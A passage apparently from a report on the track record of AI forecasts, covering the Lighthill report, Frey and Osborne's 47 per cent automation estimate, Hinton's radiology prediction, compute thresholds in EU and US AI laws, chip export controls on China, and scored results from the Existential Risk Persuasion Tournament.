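| Machines were making good progress with printed characters | Correct. Products were on sale, though people had to edit the results |
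| Handwriting "appears completely out of reach" | Mostly still true, apart from checking signatures and reading clearly written Japanese characters |
| Speech recognition worked only for very small vocabularies | No product for continuous speech, but prototypes with about 2,000 words |
| Commercially useful machine translation was unlikely | Too pessimistic. Several systems were on sale, and the European Commission used one with human editors |
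| The 1970s were the wrong decade to start on programs that write their own teaching material | Correct. Nobody had succeeded |

Lam, who did not claim to be an authority on AI, concluded with ten years of the forecasts left to run that Lighthill had probably got more right than wrong. By 2000 people could buy software that took continuous dictation, banks had machines that read handwritten cheques, and IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion by combining very fast search with human chess knowledge. Lighthill's particular judgements had aged badly, but nobody had built a general-purpose intelligence, so he was right on the central question for the whole period he had chosen and the optimists who wrote to him were wrong.

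The scientists who replied to Lighthill mostly argued about other things. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex University, said the work Lighthill dismissed was basic research with its own aim, finding the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. Without it, he argued, the two kinds of research Lighthill approved of would run short of ideas and trained people. But Sutherland also thought much British work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories, and that spending £1 million at once would be a waste. Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, complained that Lighthill had not asked the leading Americans for their opinions, and asked whether the survey gave facts and sources that others could check. McCarthy noted separately, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, that Lighthill named many authors but no specific papers.

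Researchers were also divided. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who used computers at Edinburgh to study the mind, wrote a reply that supported Lighthill on nearly everything. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, explains that Longuet-Higgins had always seen AI as a tool for understanding the brain and did not think it worth pursuing for its own sake.

In June 1973, months after the council had published the survey, the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London, in which Lighthill argued that *The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*. Michie, the psychologist Richard Gregory and John McCarthy, an American founder of the field, took part. McCarthy's notes, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), define AI as the study of intellectual mechanisms apart from their applications and from how people or animals realise them. McCarthy thought Lighthill had not recognised this even as a position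 to refute. A better forecast could not have settled that disagreement, because it was about whether general research on intelligence was a subject at all.

Lighthill made no costed recommendations, and the published version left out everything he had written about particular British projects. His report had influence through its reputation. Lam, who had sat on a government research board, compared its members to a jury he had served on at the time, since both were well-meaning people who did not know what to think and were grateful when somebody stated a firm view. Lam thought the report most strongly affected the great majority who had never read it. Lighthill had refused to write a summary because he believed the report could help only those who read it all.

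Accounts differ on how the Lighthill report affected funding. Bundy (2019), who was a young researcher at Edinburgh at the time, blames it in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* for a drastic fall in funding across the world. Bushell writes only that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, describes a loss of confidence that lasted a decade in Britain and was milder in the United States. Bundy's worldwide claim is hard to accept because American funders had their own reasons to cut back. The US National Academy of Sciences had published a damning review of machine translation in 1966, and in 1969 Congress had told the Defense Department to fund only research with a military purpose.

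AI research at Edinburgh was in trouble before Lighthill reviewed it. Senior researchers disagreed about the aims of AI and competed for computer time, and Gregory left in 1970. Howe, who later led the department, thinks the council commissioned the report because it had heard about these quarrels. In 1974 the university reorganised AI research but kept it going. Williams (2024) counts only four academic staff in the new department by 1979, though some of the others had only moved. Longuet-Higgins had gone to Sussex, Michie had a separate unit, and two theorists joined Edinburgh's computer scientists that year.

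The department still produced an influential version of the programming language Prolog, which helped shape Japan's Fifth Generation computing project. That project did much to revive British interest in AI. In 1983 the government started the Alvey Programme for information technology, and the department's staff grew from 4 to 15. The report very probably made the lean years worse. But neither Bushell nor Howe compares grants before and after it, and without those figures nobody can separate its effect from that of the quarrels.

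Lighthill's main error was in how he got from his forecasts to his recommendations. He refused to base any present decision on speculation about the years after 2000. That rule is sensible for a factory robot project, but basic research can take 40 years to produce benefits, and the rule ignored any that came after 2000. Someone with different values could have accepted all his forecasts and still funded the basic research. Highly general systems did arrive about two decades after his cut-off, and they came from neural networks, which he had classed as brain models and thought worth pursuing for what they could teach psychology. Agar traces Lighthill's advice to his career-long belief that the best research is tightly coupled to practical problems, and also finds that the council gave him a preliminary steer.

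If the forecasts had been explicit probabilities, the scientists who promised that human-level machines would arrive in the 1980s would have scored badly. Lighthill would have scored well, so the scores would not have exposed his error. The council needed a conditional forecast of what British basic research would produce over several decades with and without its money, but nobody offered one. It should also have been suspicious of Lighthill's prediction that general AI research would lose its funding. The council paid for that research, so a prediction made to it could make itself come true.

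### Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), two Oxford academics, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, estimated that 47 per cent of American employment was in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They were not advising on any particular decision, but the figure soon entered debates about education, retraining and welfare.

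Frey and Osborne began with O*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor describes the skills and tasks of each occupation. At a workshop in Oxford, they and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They gave an occupation a 1 if they judged that state-of-the-art equipment, given enough data, could do all of its tasks, and a 0 if not.

Frey and Osborne then chose nine O*NET scores for things that were hard for machines. Three concern dexterity and work in cramped spaces, two concern creativity, and four concern dealing with other people. They fitted a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical model that gives similar occupations similar probabilities, to the relation between these scores and the labels. This let them extend the 70 labels to 702 occupations. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 made up 47 per cent of total employment.

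Frey and Osborne tested the model by fitting it to half of the labelled occupations and predicting the labels of the rest. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the automatable one higher about nine times in ten. The model therefore reproduced the researchers' opinions well, but the test could not show whether those opinions were right, because it compared the predictions only with more of the same opinions. The model gave accountants and auditors a probability of 0.94, which is best read as the chance that the workshop would have called the occupation automatable. Many readers took such numbers as the chance that a worker would lose their job, although Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many jobs would be lost.

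Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn replied in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They objected that people with the same job title do different work. Frey and Osborne had given retail salespeople a 0.92 probability of automation, but only 4 per cent of those workers did their jobs with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Arntz and her colleagues used an international survey in which individual workers described their tasks. They estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, then calculated a new probability for each worker. With the same cut-off of 0.7, they found 9 per cent of workers at high risk, both across 21 countries and in the United States.

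The estimates of 47 and 9 per cent rest on the same 70 labels. The gap between them comes from how the researchers treated jobs that mix easy and difficult tasks, not from a disagreement about AI. The cut-off makes the gap look larger, because a worker whose probability of automation falls from 0.75 to 0.65 drops out of the count even though her prospects have hardly changed. The lower estimate has problems too. Talking to customers protects a salesperson's job only while customers want to talk, and many have turned out to be happy with a website. In a later OECD study, Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) estimated 14 per cent for 32 countries.

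Officials quickly took up the Oxford numbers. In 2015 Andrew Haldane, the Bank of England's chief economist, cited a similar calculation that up to 15 million British jobs were at risk. In February 2016 President Obama's economic advisers combined the Oxford probabilities with wage data and estimated that 83 per cent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation. That December the White House published a report that included both the 47 and the 9 per cent estimates and recommended investment in AI, better education and training, and more help for workers who lose their jobs. An official could have given this advice at either figure, so the fivefold difference between them mattered little to the decision. The administration left office a month later, and it is hard to trace any large programme to either estimate.

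American payroll employment then grew from about 136 million in 2013 to about 159 million at the end of 2024, and unemployment fell to 3.4 per cent in early 2023. The number of accountants and auditors rose from about 1.1 million to 1.4 million in the decade after the forecast. The number of telemarketers, whose jobs the model had given a 0.99 probability of automation, did fall sharply. Frey and Osborne wrote about what machines could do, over two decades that run until 2033, so these figures refute only the popular reading that almost half of all jobs were about to disappear.

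The popular error was therefore about adoption, since readers assumed that employers would soon automate any job a machine could do. Frey and Osborne themselves made an error about capability. They treated creativity as a barrier to automation and gave writers only about a 4 per cent probability of being automated. Since 2022, however, language models have been able to draft many kinds of text, while robots still struggle with much ordinary physical work.

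"The Future of Employment" set out the parts of its estimate, as a structured forecast does, and listed a probability for each of the 702 occupations, so the OECD's researchers could rework the estimate within three years. But it lacked a defined event and a firm date. To forecast how far employment in the high-risk occupations would fall by 2033, for example, Frey and Osborne would have needed a view on wages, regulation and customers, or would have had to say that they had none. Either statement would have warned a minister against reading the 47 per cent as a forecast of unemployment.

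### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton was a doctoral student of Longuet-Higgins at Edinburgh when the Lighthill report came out, and later became one of the main developers of neural networks. At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, which would be November 2026.

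Hinton reasoned that a network could get far more experience than a doctor, because it could learn from more images than anyone could look at in a career. Neural networks were already better than other methods at recognising objects in photographs. The timing also made some sense, since an American doctor needs about five years after medical school to qualify as a radiologist, and someone who began in 2016 would have started work just as the forecast was supposed to come true. Hinton added that there were already plenty of radiologists.

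On some narrow tasks, AI performed roughly as he expected. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) compared the usual reading by two radiologists with a system in which AI decided which scans needed a second reader. Screening with AI detected 6.1 cancers per thousand women, against 5.1 with the usual method, and radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings. At least one radiologist still looked at every scan. Other researchers had found that a neural network trained to spot pneumonia at one hospital could do worse on images from another, which gives hospitals a reason to keep a doctor in charge.

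Training bodies did not take the advice. Deena Mousa (2025), writing in the magazine *Works in Progress*, reports that American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, and that vacancies were also at record levels. The average radiologist earned $520,000, over 48 per cent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36 per cent over the same period, so the real increase was about a tenth, but pay should have fallen if machines were replacing radiologists. At the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, the number of radiologists grew by 55 per cent between 2016 and 2025. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists estimated that hospitals had 29 per cent fewer radiologists than they needed in 2024, and expected the shortage to reach 39 per cent by 2029.

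Some medical students took the warning seriously. Sit and colleagues (2020), in *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology*, surveyed 484 students, and 49 per cent said that AI made them less likely to consider radiology. What students say about a career is weaker evidence than what they choose, and American radiology programmes continued to fill nearly all their places. Hinton was also only one of many people telling students that AI would change the job.

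In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and that AI would make radiologists more efficient as well as more accurate. This is a reasonable forecast, but it no longer supports the advice. If radiologists become more efficient, hospitals may need fewer of them, or doctors may order more scans because each one is cheaper and quicker to read. Interpreting images is also only part of the job, and took just 36 per cent of radiologists' time in one study that Mousa cites.

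Hinton's error was partly about capability, since doing well on selected tasks in five or ten years is not the same as doing better than radiologists, but it was mostly about adoption and the step from the forecast to a recommendation. His advice depended on three things: machines had to read scans better than doctors, hospitals had to let them do it without a doctor, and demand for radiologists had to fall as a result. If the first had a probability of 0.9, the second 0.4 given the first, and the third 0.5 given both, the probability of all three would be 0.18. These numbers are invented, but writing down any estimates for the three would have shown a critic that Hinton had argued only for the first.

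He would also have had to consider the consequences of being wrong. If radiologists work for about 35 years after they qualify, five years without new trainees would eventually leave the profession about a seventh smaller. Hospitals that discovered the mistake would have waited another five years for the first replacements. Training bodies could more safely have kept their places open and reviewed the number each year as hospitals bought the software and learned how much work it saved.

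## What do AI laws and export controls assume about future systems?

Companies cannot ignore a forecast built into a law the way training bodies could ignore Hinton's advice about radiologists. Several AI laws contain an unstated forecast. They apply to models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute, so they assume that the models that need oversight in later years will still exceed that threshold. American limits on selling chips to China depend on related beliefs about how fast AI will advance and how much computing power it will need.

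### Where lawmakers drew the line

| Rule | Models covered | Main duties | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | The Commission |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked January 2025) | Over 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the government | The Secretary of Commerce |
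| California's SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | Over 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | Write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, hire auditors | A state agency, from 2027 |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Over 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report on new models and on critical incidents | The legislature, with yearly advice from the state's technology department |
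| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety protocol, report incidents within 72 hours | The legislature |

The EU's number has the fullest official explanation. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities", and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to July 2026, still gives the threshold as 10²⁵. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* describes the threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models and puts the cost of training one at tens of millions of euros, but does not explain why 10²⁵ was the right number. The Commission's original proposal of 2021 had no such threshold, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on it in December 2023. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025),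 a study for the Commission's research centre, says only that the number was "likely" chosen to match the best models of the time.

President Biden's order gave no reason for 10²⁶, and *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the figure arbitrary. It also lists an outside estimate of 2.2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, the leading model when both thresholds appeared. By that estimate, the EU's threshold was low enough to cover a model already on sale, while the American one was more than four times GPT-4's training compute. In effect, the White House assumed that monitoring would first be needed for the next generation of models. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, the first model in its data above 10²⁶ was Grok-3, which the company xAI released in February 2025. President Trump had revoked the order the month before, though the government may already have received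 some reports about such models because the order also covered planned training.

In California, State Senator Scott Wiener wanted SB 1047 to cover the largest developers and leave start-ups alone. His first draft, from February 2024, also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, even if later models needed less compute to reach that level. Critics objected that this would eventually catch small companies, and Wiener replaced the wording with a test based on cost. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill, partly because of another capability forecast, made without a date or probability, that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it covered.

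Wiener's next bill, SB 53, has lighter duties, and its text comes closest to stating that its threshold will become outdated. In their findings, the legislators wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law. In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act. The version that passed in June 2025 had the same $100 million test as SB 1047, but it also covered cheaper models trained on a frontier model's outputs. Amendments in 2026 brought the act close to SB 53.

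### Counting the operations

For most language models, a developer can estimate training compute before training starts:

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). For each token, the computer first runs the model forward to make a prediction. This takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backward to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. A model with 10¹¹ parameters and 1.67 × 10¹³ tokens therefore needs

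6 × 10¹¹ × 1.67 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵ operations,

and sits almost exactly on the EU's line.

The formula leaves out some of the work that grows with the length of the text, but this rarely matters much. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations from the formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. Counting the wrong parameters is a bigger mistake. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's limit. Counting every parameter would have given 6 × 10²⁵, well above the limit.

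A regulator can check an estimate of training compute by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed the developer achieved. Erben and colleagues report that this hardware-based figure usually agrees with the original estimate, and that the two differ by a factor of two at most. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of close to 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 16,384 H100s, the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 18 days.

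SB 1047 also contained an implicit forecast about prices. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million hours of H100 time. If a developer rents each chip for $2 an hour, the training costs $139 million, which is above the bill's $100 million threshold. Below about $1.44 an hour, the cost drops under $100 million and the bill would not have covered the same model. As chips got cheaper, the bill would have covered fewer models at any given level of compute, unless developers kept spending more.

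### How the line ages

Developers keep getting the same performance from less computation through better data, designs and training methods. If efficiency triples each year, training a model that once took 10²⁵ operations would take a third of that after one year and a ninth, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴, after two. In the example above, a developer could by then match the original model's abilities with a third of the parameters and a third of the tokens. The new model would be just as dangerous, but the EU's presumption would no longer apply to it.

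Tripling each year is a reasonable central figure, but estimates vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, rounds that result to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5 times. Amodei used a factor of two in his Senate testimony, then guessed four in January 2025.

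| Yearly efficiency gain | Basis | Compute after two years for a capability that first took 10²⁵ | Years until it takes a tenth of the original compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | Slow end of Ho and colleagues' interval | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 |
| 2 times | Amodei, 2023 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 |
| 2.8 times | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 |
| 4 times | Amodei, 2025 | 6.3 × 10²³ | 1.7 |
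| 5.3 times | Fast end of the interval | 3.6 × 10²³ | 1.4 |

DeepSeek-V3 fits the middle of this range. Released 21 months after the original GPT-4, it did better on common tests with about a seventh of the estimated compute, a roughly threefold gain in efficiency each year. But it is one case, and DeepSeek may have benefited from text that other companies' models had produced.

These estimates also have weaknesses as a guide to law. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and abilities that matter for biological weapons may not improve at the same rate. Erben and colleagues point out that testing efficiency at the scale of the largest models is prohibitively expensive, so most of the evidence comes from smaller ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that many of the gains grow with the scale of training and that small models have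 improved much more slowly. If this is right, dangerous abilities will take longer to reach cheap models than the table suggests. The trend could also continue for a long time, since *GATE* considers it more likely than not that efficiency will improve by another factor of 10,000, which would take ten years at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year.

### Computation after the first training run

A model's abilities also depend on what developers do after pre-training, the first run in which it learns from a huge body of text. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) proposed that regulators count only the computation used in pre-training. They reported that fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model, usually took about 1 per cent as much computation as pre-training, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. They also cited evidence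 that improvements made after pre-training could help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10²³ operations could match one at the EU's threshold.

The argument that later training was too small to count soon became outdated. Developers began to use large amounts of computation for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and learns from its successes, and in July 2025 xAI presented Grok 4 as having used about as much for this as for pre-training. Heim was also one of the four researchers who wrote the study for the Commission. They advise regulators to count all computation that directly changes the model unless there is a clear reason to leave it out, and add that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. SB 53 also explicitly counts later training.

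None of these laws counts the computation a model uses when it answers a question. Since late 2024, developers have sold "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps and do better on hard problems when given more computing power. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from such methods, though larger training runs still help.

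*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives an example of how this could affect a threshold. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations, below every threshold in the first table, might use 10,000 times as much computation per answer and perform like one trained with 10²⁷, which is above them all. The extra computation is expensive for a company with millions of customers, but much less so for a single attacker. If the model has 10¹¹ parameters and an answer has 1,000 tokens, an ordinary answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, and one with the extra computation takes 2 × 10¹⁸. A user could get five million of these longer-computed answers with the computation needed to train a model at the EU's threshold.

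Ord's figures are illustrative, and nobody has shown that such a large boost works for most tasks. He suggests keeping the 10²⁶ threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that the EU's threshold could cover reasoning models only under a quite loose reading of "used for its training", although the Commission's power to update the rules would help. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds no obligation tied to run-time computation in either the EU Act or the revoked American order.

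### Raise the line or lower it?

Efficiency gains let dangerous models fall below the compute threshold, while rising budgets push more models above it, including some that nobody worries about any longer. The training compute of notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year. Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028 (median 165) and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶ (median 81), both 90 per cent intervals. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Erben and colleagues' forecast for 10²⁵ runs from 25 models at the low end for August 2025 to 2,007 at the high end for August 2026, which is too wide a range for the Commission to use in deciding how many inspectors to hire.

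These forecasts are difficult to check because many developers no longer disclose their training compute. By June 2025, Epoch AI had found just over 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by searching recent releases from leading laboratories, the top of the test rankings and the most-downloaded open models. This count is a minimum, and it is near the bottom of the range that Erben and colleagues forecast for August 2025.

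Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶, so that officials can focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and reviewing it twice a year. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio, who has warned of catastrophic risks from AI, also supported a revision, together with a way for companies to contest the presumption.

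The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this without reopening the whole law, through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object. In February 2026, a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update. On 2 August, with the 2023 threshold still in place, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

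Whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. The Commission would have to raise it as fast as training compute grows to follow the most advanced models, or lower it as fast as efficiency improves to keep catching the abilities of 2023. A threshold that stays at 10²⁵ serves neither purpose for long. After two years, following the most advanced models would require a threshold of 1.6 to 2.5 × 10²⁶. Catching the same abilities would require one of 1.1 × 10²⁴ if efficiency triples each year, which is about 150 to 225 times lower.

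The Act's definition supports raising the threshold as models improve, since "high impact" abilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen remains just as dangerous after a better model appears, unless society has adapted, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Officials who raise the threshold are therefore implicitly forecasting that defences will improve about as fast as dangerous abilities spread, and they should have to state that forecast.

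The threshold could also move automatically. Erben and colleagues consider setting it at a tenth of the size of the largest known training run, and Kumar and Manning expect such a threshold to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But companies would find it hard to plan around, leading laboratories could influence it by choosing what to disclose, and it would still miss efficient models with dangerous abilities.

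### The case for a crude filter

Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a poor measure of risk, and defend it as the best way to decide which models deserve a closer look. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model's design. The measure is cheap to calculate, and it spares small firms because large training runs cost a lot. Direct tests of a model's abilities are a better guide to danger, but nobody can run them on a model that does not exist yet. (For rules that start when tests find a dangerous ability, see "How can governments act when forecasts disagree?")

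This defence is convincing for light duties. Under the decision rule in the first section, weak evidence of danger is enough to justify a cheap safeguard, and notifying the government costs a company little compared with a training run worth tens of millions of euros. Heim and Koessler would use the compute threshold to trigger notification and testing, and the test results to decide which precautions the developer must take. SB 1047 attached heavier duties to its threshold, because a developer above it had to be able to shut the model down and could be sued over its precautions. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, for which a crude threshold is good enough.

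The EU can also correct the threshold's mistakes in both directions. A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite being above the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it, taking into account the model's tested abilities and number of users. This makes the forecast behind the threshold less important, provided that the Commission has enough staff to look for dangerous models below it. If hundreds of models soon exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, the staff may not have time for that search.

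Compute is easier to forecast than capability. Sarma and colleagues count its growth among the few inputs to AI forecasting with real predictive value, because it follows from the economics of hardware and from investments companies have already made. It is less certain how dangerous a system built with a given amount of compute will be, and the thresholds rest on an unstated assumption about this.

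### Chips for China

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It argued that China was using such technology to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. These concerns were about uses of AI that already existed or seemed close, and the department did not give a date for any future ability. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its best chip with slower connections, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. In October 2023 the department restricted the H800 too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was much weaker for training.

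In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went further with the AI Diffusion Framework, which covered chip sales to most of the world. It also restricted exports of the most advanced models, which it identified by the 10²⁶-operation threshold, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes. The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025. It had stopped sales of the H20 in April but allowed them again in July, against Anthropic's advice. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the proceeds.

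In January 2026, the Commerce Department relaxed its rule on exporting advanced chips to China. The 2023 rule generally required a licence for any chip whose processing score (speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation) reached 4,800, and the department presumed that it would refuse. It now considers applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and stay within a limit on memory speed. Nvidia's H20 scores about 2,400 and its H200 about 15,800. Nvidia may send China at most half as many H200s as it sells to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first.

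Suppose that export controls leave Chinese developers with a tenth of the compute that American developers have. If efficiency triples each year and both sides learn the new methods, the Chinese developers can match any given American model about 2.1 years later. The delay would be 3.9 years at the slow end of the estimates above and 1.4 years at the fast end. It would be shorter if the Chinese developers' compute also grew. Efficiency gains therefore limit how long a lead lasts, but they do not make controls pointless, contrary to what some people concluded from DeepSeek's success.

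The value of a two-year lead depends on when it occurs. In an invented example, China would be able to make enough good chips of its own by 2035, but controls spur it to do so by 2032. If AI that can transform a country's military or economy arrives in 2028, controls give the United States an advantage when it matters most. If it arrives in 2036, controls have only helped China become independent sooner and cost American companies sales. Someone who expects powerful AI soon should therefore favour tighter controls than someone who expects it late, even if they agree about everything else. Amodei stated his forecast openly when he argued for controls in January 2025, writing that AI smarter than almost all humans would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would need millions of chips. Officials have mostly stated other parts of the argument.

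| Belief | Policy it supports | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|
| The United States needs "as large of a lead as possible" in the most important technologies | Tight controls | Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, September 2022 |
| Extraordinarily capable AI will quite likely arrive before 2029 | Tight controls | Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, in March 2025, after leaving office |
| The leading models are converging, and none is improving itself so fast that it leaves the rest behind | Selling | David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, August 2025 |
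| Chinese developers who use American chips will come to depend on them | Selling | Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, July 2025 |
| American customers are already moving to better chips, which China will not get | Selling | President Trump, December 2025 |

Buchanan's statement is the only one here that gives a date for an AI capability, and he made it when he could no longer act on it. Sacks addressed the pace of progress and rejected the forecast that most strongly supports controls, that the leading company will pull away from the others. If several companies stay close together, a country gains less from being a year ahead. But Sacks was describing the models of 2025, and an adviser who wants to sell chips that will work for years needs to forecast what developers will do with them later.

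Lutnick's argument depends more on how people will use chips than on what AI will be able to do. It works only if Chinese companies keep buying American chips when they could switch to domestic ones, and the Chinese government lets them. Early in 2026, Chinese officials were discouraging purchases of the H200, which counts against his argument.

Trump's reasoning revives an older policy, which Sullivan had rejected, of trying to keep the United States a couple of generations ahead. A fixed limit on chip performance becomes stricter every year relative to the best American chips, while a limit that rises with them keeps the gap about the same. The choice between the two depends on whether the size of the gap matters more than China's total computing power. The January rule also caps the number of chips, which makes sense only if total computing power matters too. The administration has not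 published a forecast of what Chinese developers could train with the chips it allows, although anyone with the number of chips, their speed and the formulas above could make a first estimate in an afternoon.

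## How accurate have forecasts of AI capabilities been?

An official who relies on an estimate like that should know how accurate such estimates have been. Since 2022, several organisations have collected dated, numerical forecasts of AI from hundreds of people, and some of these can now be scored because their dates have passed. Most of the scored forecasts look one to three years ahead and concern test results, revenue or other things that somebody already measures. The forecasts that get the most attention, about when AI will match people at everything, can't be scored yet, and the evidence about their accuracy is much weaker.

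### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters to predict threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* mistakenly lists 89 specialists and 80 superforecasters. The tournament had four stages over four months. Participants forecast alone, then in teams of only specialists or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The institute gave them incentives for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

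In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Neither group materially changed the other's views, although both had months to present their best arguments. Ignorance of the other group's arguments therefore cannot explain much of the eightfold gap.

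An official might try to settle the matter by asking who has been more accurate so far. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in September 2025, scores the forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI systems later did.

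| What AI achieved | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The actual score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| The actual score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

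If each row counts as a yes-or-no event, the specialists' Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. But the four questions amount to closer to one independent test than four, because all of them depended on how fast language models would improve. ChatGPT came out a month after the participants made their last forecasts.

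The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. The median specialist expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Participants also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

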